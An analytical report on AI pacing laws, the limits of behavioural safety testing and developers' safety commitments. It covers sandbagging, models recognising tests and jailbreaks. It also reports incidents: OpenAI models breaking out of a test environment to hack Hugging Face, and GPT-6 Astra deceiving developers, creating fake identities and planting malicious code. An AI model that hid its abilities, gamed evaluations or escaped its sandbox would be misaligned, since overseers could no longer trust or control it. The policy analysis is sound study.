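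If American developers slow down while a Chinese rival continues at full speed, the time they gain before losing their lead equals the lead, however much they slow. Suppose they are eight months ahead and drop to half speed. The rival catches up after 16 months, during which the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained eight months. At three-quarters speed, the rival takes 32 months to catch up and the Americans make 24 months' worth of progress, which again gains eight months.

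This assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on that of American developers. Some foreign developers learn from American models, for instance by training on their answers, so slower American releases might slow them too. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched the best American models in July, which suggests the American lead may not be long. A slowdown of more than a few months probably requires China's agreement, or a belief that losing the race is less dangerous than winning it at full speed.

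### A sudden jump after a pause

Chip production and research on training methods can continue during a pause on training. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years while computing power doubles annually and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result each year. When the freeze ends, developers will have four times the computing power and methods four times as efficient. Their first new models could have 16 times the effective training compute of the last ones, and testers would have to deal with the whole jump at once.

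Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually, perhaps letting each training run be at most twice as large as the last. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, though they would still buy some to serve customers. SB 27 would have less of this problem than a moratorium because it would let research continue and would adjust its limits every quarter. But a company could still switch chips from serving customers to research on the day a cap ended.

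### The benefits people would wait for

Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure just a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. SB 27 would let hospitals keep using existing models and buy new ones immediately, so the main loss would come from better models arriving later. Any cures that were delayed as a result would come too late for patients who died in the meantime.

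The case for waiting depends on how large the danger is. If a one-year slowdown led to 8 million deaths by delaying medical treatments, it would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation, given a world population of about 8 billion. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could easily believe a year of safety research would do this, but if the chance is only 0.01%, a reduction that large is impossible. The year would also have to produce better safeguards. If developers spent it preparing for the end of the restrictions, the delay would harm patients without making AI safer.

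### Who might pass a pacing law

SB 27 has more political support than a bill this strict would have had a year earlier. Mowshowitz endorses it now but wouldn't have then, because he would have worried about clumsy enforcement. Newsweek reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants governments to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. Governor Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI measures, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), though that isn't a promise to sign SB 27.

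As of 9 December 2026, no committee had considered SB 27 or SB 11. White expects the session to begin in earnest on 4 January (*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The legislature has yet to set the cap's percentage or the length of the waiting period. SB 27 would barely affect Larch's maker if the cap were 80% and the wait one week, but it would be close to a moratorium if the cap were 10% and the wait a year.

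## Can tests show that a model is safe?

Most of the proposals depend on someone testing a model and drawing the right conclusion, so a certificate based on weak evidence is unreliable. A cap on computing power is an exception because it works whether or not anyone understands the models a company builds.

### Looking for a dangerous ability

Suppose evaluators want to know whether Larch could help criminals attack a power grid. They first describe the threat, perhaps a small gang with one competent hacker, and choose tasks the gang would have to complete. Some tests are quizzes about hacking. Others are practical exercises such as capture the flag, in which the model must break into a prepared computer and find hidden text. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the practical exercises as invaluable for judging whether a model can devise attacks at an expert's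 level.

The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They give Larch suitable tools, adapt the instructions to it and, if the company agrees, use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also let it try each task more than once. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model from Meta, counts a hacking exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of revealing the ability from 5% to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

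A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because Larch may have lacked the ability, run out of time, needed a different tool or held back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources. It also concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder.

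### How much a clean record proves

Other tests measure how often a model does something. Evaluators might send Larch thousands of harmful requests and find that it refuses every one.

If Larch complies with a share p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bound p with 95% confidence, the evaluators find the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

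After 3,000 trials without a failure, the evaluators can be 95% confident that Larch complies with fewer than one request in 1,000. If customers send 10 million such requests a year, that still allows up to 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in ten million, or one failure a year, the evaluators would need 30 million trials without a failure. At one cent each, these would cost $300,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But a long hacking exercise might cost $500 an attempt, and 30 million of those would cost $15 billion.

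The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluators send 30 different requests 100 times each, and Larch's answer depends only on the request, they have effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about one in ten. Sending each request only once doesn't solve the problem, because a model can refuse a request and then comply when it is repeated word for word. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures at every setting it tried, including a failure rate of about 5.5% with randomness set to zero. Evaluators therefore need to send many different requests, several times each.

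Deliberate misuse also breaks the assumption that test requests resemble real ones. An attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts at something that works one time in 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and a good attacker will do better by learning from refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. If all 3,000 of the evaluators' requests were in the present tense, a perfect score would not show whether the model refuses harmful requests in the past tense.

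New uses cause a similar problem without an attacker. Suppose Larch behaves dangerously only when it controls a certain kind of factory equipment, and one test request in a million involves that equipment. The chance that 3,000 tests include such a request is 0.3%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if the dangerous situation would come up about once or less, on average, in a set of tests, testers can't reliably estimate the risk from the model's answers, even if they choose each question based on earlier answers. In the paper's mathematical model, testers can overcome this limit by examining the system's internals.

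Better sampling makes rare failures easier to find and measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that searches for the requests most likely to cause severe behaviour and estimates how probable that behaviour is under an assumed mix of requests. It worked on ten open-weight models and two frontier models. However, the estimate is only as good as the assumed mix, which may not reflect the requests that criminals deliberately choose.

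Aviation has standards for how much work must go into showing that software is safe, depending on how serious a failure would be. It doesn't rely on counting failures. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the aircraft software standard DO-178C warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that frontier AI has no standard for how much work is required, so developers decide for themselves.

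### Tests that stop too soon

Evaluators often give a model much less time than a determined attacker would. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than usual. Each model made five separate attempts at every task and could submit several answers in each.

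The extra budget made little difference on some tasks. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score on a software engineering benchmark. On difficult mathematics, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, but the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

The hacking results matter most for certification. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study couldn't measure their maximum performance. At $5 per million tokens, reaching that limit would cost $250, and a criminal gang could afford to spend much more. The gang could also tell whether a break-in had worked, just as the models in these exercises received feedback when they succeeded.

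Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small, fixed budget can increasingly understate models' ability as they improve. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report how scores change with the budget instead of a single number. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more broadly that a statement about what a model can do is really a statement about the test set-up unless it describes how testers tried to get the model to do it.

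### Models that hold back

A larger budget won't help if a model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the testers. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were sandbagging.

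The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still worse than tossing a coin. Training on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the testers still struggled to tell them apart.

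This is better news for a certifier than the scores suggest, because a certifier mainly needs to know what Larch can do, not whether Larch was hiding it. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to restore in models trained to hide them than in a model that underperforms without such training. They also used only one base model and one team of testers, so a regulator can't use the results to estimate how often real evaluators would fail.

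*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains that more test questions won't remove the difficulty, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Behavioural tests therefore set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit unless it cooperates.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and judged which were which. They scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model rates the test record as more likely to come from a test 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

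The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) sets out the main results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models remarked that they were in a test, it had little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a similar result from Anthropic in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The effect seems to vary with the model and the behaviour, so a certifier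 can't assume that recognising a test leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

A fairly small difference between how a model behaves in tests and in real use can reverse a safety verdict. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%, and the model has passed when it should have failed. Running the same tests more often would only measure the 5% more precisely.

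*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The refusal was honest, but a certification law would need a rule on whether a model can go on sale when no evaluator will give a verdict.

Researchers have had some success in getting around this problem. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) trained a model to write code in a particular style during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it wrote as it would for a real user. The researchers had trained this harmless habit into the model themselves, so they could tell when the adjustment had worked. An evaluator examining Larch would need access to the model's internals to try the same method, and wouldn't know whether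 it had worked.

### A week with the model

Outside evaluators rarely get that access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal activity and allows some further training. White-box access gives evaluators a full view and much more freedom to alter the model.

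Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the EU's Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The team in the sandbagging game that got one model in five right had 160 hours, the equivalent of four people working full time for a week. That team could also examine the models' internals, which many outside evaluators can't.

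Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that because models can recognize tests, evaluators need deeper access, especially when testing for deception and loss of control. Apollo would benefit from the change, but the sandbagging game supports its argument, since training the models worked best there. Companies have reasons to resist, because an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model, and staff have to supervise the visit. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers and having evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site.

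A longer evaluation is more likely to be out of date when it ends, because companies often keep changing a model until shortly before release. After 20 business days, the evaluators may have a thorough report on a version that the company won't release. To avoid this, the company would have to stop changing the model during the evaluation or ask the evaluators to repeat the tests that the changes could affect.

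### The case against behavioural assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) directly challenge certification by testing in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They use "behavioural assurance" to mean evidence from what a model does, including adversarial testing. They accept this evidence for some purposes, such as showing that a model has an ability or measuring bias. But they argue that it can't establish that a model has no hidden objective or won't deceive people, because a model that conceals either problem produces the same evidence as a model without it.

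One paper examined 21 laws, voluntary codes and other policies, and compared the model access that each policy's accepted evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators normally get. It calls the difference the "audit gap". By its count, every policy has this gap for at least one claim. The paper also argues that commercial and international competition pushes governments to accept quick tests in place of deeper checks, and that once one law accepts such tests, later laws are likely to copy it.

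The paper's reasoning about hidden properties is sound, and the sandbagging game supports it, but its reading of the law is less convincing. It gives California's SB 53 its worst rating on the grounds that the act implicitly relies on developers being able to show that dangerous properties are absent. But the act requires a company to publish its framework and summarise its assessments, and a company can do both while admitting that it doesn't know whether Larch has a hidden objective. The paper checks only four of the 21 policies against the original texts, and it acknowledges that its claim of a widening gap is a judgement, not a measurement. Its argument is stronger against a certification law than against most of the laws it examines, because a certifier would have to state that the model is safe.

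Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. For example, a developer might claim that Larch reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe (a simple program that reads the model's internal activity), an experiment showing which parts of the model produce the refusal, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment and publish the result, even if the check failed.

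Probes have done well in some experiments. Seth and Sankarapu cite a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception is rare, however, most of the answers it flags would be honest. Among a million answers of which 100 are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. In the sandbagging game, probes identified one of the sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged harmless ones.

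They concede that their plan could replace one kind of weak assurance with another, so they want three kinds of evidence and a voluntary trial first. They expect that current secure environments could handle some of this work for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but not the full set of checks for models with over 405 billion. Larch, with a trillion weights, is in the larger group. If the trial fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove, which would be sensible even before the trial.

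### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

Other dangerous industries operate without proof that nothing can go wrong. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and test results are one part of the evidence. OpenAI hopes to develop safety cases for AI.

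The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it can't do the dangerous thing, however hard someone tries to make it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* predicts that this argument will stop working as models improve, and that developers will need stronger ones, starting with control. The argument already fails for Larch, which is widely known to be able to break into networks. Its maker has to argue instead that refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring will stop people from using this ability and stop Larch from using it unprompted.

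Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten gets through. A good safety case therefore needs an explanation of why the layers wouldn't fail together, and a good reviewer will spend most of the time on it.

Testing safeguards is easier than proving that a model lacks an ability, because the testers know what they are trying to make the model do. They can also report how much work it took to get past the safeguards. Ratings for burglary-resistant safes similarly state how many minutes a safe resisted an expert with certain tools. A rating for Larch might state that its safeguards resisted ten skilled people for a month. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards have become less successful but still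 work relatively often, so many models would get a poor rating.

Staged release adds evidence that laboratory tests cannot produce. The company could first offer Larch to a few hundred vetted customers and monitor what happens. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the company should see about ten in 10 million conversations, provided its monitoring detects them. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study that examined more than 300,000 interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. If the early results are bad, the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

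Outside testing can also make a product safer without proving it safe. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Under some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Internal tests can have larger consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model after poor alignment results.

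*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found no established method for writing safety cases and no consensus on the standard they should meet. The lack of a standard is a serious weakness, because a well-paid writer could make a weak case look thorough and a cautious official could reject a strong one. The paper also says that a convincing case for a model with significant dangerous abilities may require breakthroughs in safety research. Even *Certified Safe*, which argues for a system of approval, calls showing compliance "a deep challenge".

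### A certificate that present methods could support

Current testing methods could support a certificate with a narrow scope and an expiry date. A certificate for Larch might state that evaluators had 20 business days with the final version, including a copy without refusals that they could train further. They gave Larch up to 50 million tokens per attempt and found that it could break into well-defended networks, but did not find that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. With the safeguards on, ten skilled testers spent a month trying to get it to attack a power grid and failed. The certificate would apply only to Larch on the company's own servers, for six months or until someone changed the model, its tools or its safeguards.

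The certificate would not state that Larch is safe, that it has no hidden objectives or that it will behave in use as it did in the tests. If a law required those statements, either every frontier model would be kept off the market or evaluators would get used to signing statements they don't know to be true. The certificate should also record any signs that Larch recognised that it was being tested, and what the evaluators did about them.

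Some parts of this certificate deserve more trust than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a finding that a model can do something under test conditions still holds if the model behaves differently elsewhere. In that case, though, a claim about how often it misbehaves becomes weaker, and a claim that it stays below a limit might be false. Test evidence therefore gives better grounds for blocking a model than for approving one, but a system that only blocked models on test evidence would let those that nobody could assess properly go on sale.

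Regulators could deal with part of that problem by treating an ability as present whenever good tests can't rule it out. Several companies did this in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under this approach, some harmless models would have safeguards they didn't need, and some scientists would have reasonable questions refused. That seems acceptable when the risk is biological weapons, but it would be much harder to justify for minor fraud.

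Secret evidence needs a similar rule. A developer may have good reason not to publish a test about making a pathogen, but it can show the test to approved reviewers in confidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when even confidential review is impossible, researchers should not use the evidence to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The rule is meant for a scientific conference, but it would suit a regulator just as well.

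If the company wanted to publish Larch's weights, it could no longer rely on the month of failed attacks on the safeguards as evidence of safety. It would have to argue that Larch can't cause a catastrophe even if people retrain it. Larch's hacking results already contradict this inability argument. For a model without such results, the evaluators would have to rely on the inability argument, which tests support least well.

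## Do developers keep safety commitments that no law enforces?

A company that can't show its model is safe can choose not to sell it. If developers reliably did so, a certifier would mostly confirm choices they had already made. The leading developers have promised to hold back models they can't make safe enough, and they have sometimes done so to their own disadvantage. But they have also rewritten several of those promises as competition increased.

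### From threshold to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through every stage of a safety framework. The first stage is the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

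OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

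Because of that finding, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added programs that monitor its reasoning and actions, and gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. When OpenAI tried requests designed to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

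OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is too vague to determine whether 91.5% passes. The company's leadership decides whether safeguards meet it, and can overrule its internal safety advisers. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient. The release began two days later, at first only for businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

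### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the policies of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

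Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so the low scores partly reflect AI companies' inexperience. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow from other industries.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had identified. To address loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Seven of the 12 gave internal auditors no role.

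Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. If Larch's maker promised only that it "may consider" a pause when the risk became "unacceptable", it could release anything without breaking that promise. Counting broken promises will therefore make companies with vague commitments look better than those with precise ones.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

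The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The Institute campaigns for binding rules, as does Encode, an advocacy group run by one of the reviewers, so a company might fairly dispute its letter grade. The finding about the pledges is easier to check, at least for companies that publish their old policies.

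### What three companies promised and changed

ARI, which also wants binding federal standards, similarly claims that in about two years the top three companies all "walked back or worked around" their safety promises. It gives no examples, but the companies' own documents contain some.

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer dropping a voluntary safety commitment. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

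In October 2024, a year after publishing the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed some of its own requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses added very little risk, which is believable, and it deserves credit for reporting them. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

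In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, a change it called minor. The standard already didn't require the company to defend against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it dropped its promise to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A promise like this is easy to keep while the threshold is far away, and this threshold was no longer far away, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic expected to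 have to pause.

People still argue about how serious the change was. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the promise, defends the new policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports Karnofsky's view that specific commitments were a mistake and that a company should set ambitious goals instead. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying that they might revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The commenter argues that if the policy had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so in writing.

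The rewrite also added duties, including regular risk reports and published safety goals. Anthropic kept a promise from late 2025 to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any other company can.

OpenAI loosened its policy in a more limited way in April 2025, when it gave itself the option of adjusting its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and find that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are reasonable limits, although OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness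 Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) compares what the policy permits with what it appears to promise, and concludes that self-regulation is not enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI separated its legal duties from its wider promises by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that the law does not require. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, so keeping the extra practices in a separate document probably lets OpenAI change them with less legal risk. By August, OpenAI had begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

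Google DeepMind's record is harder to judge. The Index lists it among the companies that weakened a pledge to pause, and the Index's reviewers couldn't tell which body inside the company could stop a release against the executives' wishes. But they credited the company with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Google said the early version was experimental, but people outside the company could already use it.

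ARI's charge is therefore right about Anthropic. It is too strong for OpenAI, which added an exception but says it then followed its strictest rule in 2026. "Worked around" seems a fair description of Google DeepMind's Gemini release. The more serious claim, that Google DeepMind retreated from a pledge to pause, depends mostly on the Index reviewers' judgement.

### When OpenAI held models back

The best test of OpenAI's promises came after the Index stopped collecting evidence. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company didn't name the other four. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting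 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power.

On 28 September the company went further and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of the model it had released earlier in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

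OpenAI cancelled the model at a commercially bad time, the day before its annual developer conference, when some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but thought OpenAI would have noticed that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns. OpenAI may also have had political reasons. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. Even so, OpenAI gave up a finished product, apparently without any official ordering it to, which is the strongest evidence that a voluntary commitment can survive commercial pressure.

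At Anthropic, too, the written promise seems to have mattered less than whether the people in charge thought the danger was real. The company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause. Grades for written policies don't predict conduct well either. In August OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic, whose policy had the higher grade, maintained that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had little way to check.

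Jackson approves of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but thinks it shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make. Google, Meta and the company formerly called xAI were behind, so they had more to gain from rushing.

OpenAI can also sincerely misjudge how safe its models are. On 1 September it called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date". In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never had. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes how Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation,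 which makes the result harder to interpret, as with other tests of this kind. But it also attacked targets it had said were real.

A certifier with the British results might have delayed Astra or required more work on it first. A careful company can misjudge its own model, so independent checks are useful even if every developer keeps its promises.

In November, OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce to work inside the company and assess its models' alignment and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. No American law in force required this arrangement, and OpenAI can end it if it dislikes the results.

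Employees can put pressure on a company too. By August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Axios gives no reasons for the departures, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI was breaking its promises. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, staff help enforce safety commitments, at least while rivals are eager to hire them.

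### The race as a game

A simple game shows why a company that wants to be careful might still hurry. Suppose Larch's maker and one rival have each finished a model that needs two more months of safety work. If both wait, or both release now, each earns $500 million from sales. If only one waits, it earns $200 million and the other earns $800 million. A company that skips the safety work also loses an average of $100 million to lawsuits and departing customers. The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars, with Larch's maker first.

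| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's maker waits | 500, 500 | 200, 700 |
| Larch's maker releases now | 700, 200 | 400, 400 |

Larch's maker earns $200 million more by releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn $400 million each, although each would earn $500 million if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public also gets two models with unfinished safeguards.

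A binding rule changes the result if the expected penalty for skipping the work is more than $200 million. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, a company that rushes while its rival waits would still gain $699 million instead of $700 million, so the fine makes no practical difference. A European fine of €300 million, for a company with €10 billion in turnover, would be enough if the company were certain to pay it, but not if the chance of paying were 50%. A rule that keeps the model off the market until the work is finished doesn't depend on the size or likelihood of a fine. But if it binds only Larch's maker, the rival still rushes and takes most of the sales.

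Under a rule that binds both companies, each earns $100 million more than it would in the race, so a developer can sincerely ask for a law that it wouldn't follow alone. OpenAI makes this argument in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). It proposes that developers agree on shared limits to how capable AI becomes compared with people, and says that OpenAI's September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

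The companies don't always need a law to make them wait. If the average loss from skipping the safety work rose above $300 million, each would earn more by waiting, whatever the other did. OpenAI may have thought it was in that position after the Hugging Face hack and the lawsuits that followed. If so, GPT-6.1 wasn't worth releasing, and we can learn less from the decision to hold it back about what OpenAI would do with a model that looked safer but still posed a large risk to other people.

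Repeated competition can also help. Suppose the two companies face the same choice with every generation of models, and each promises to wait as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains $200 million once, then loses $100 million in every later generation because its rival stops waiting too. If a company values profit in each generation at a fraction *d* of the same profit one generation earlier, the promise holds when 100 × d/(1 − d) is at least 200, or when *d* is at least two-thirds. A company that fears going out of business before the next generation won't value later profits that highly.

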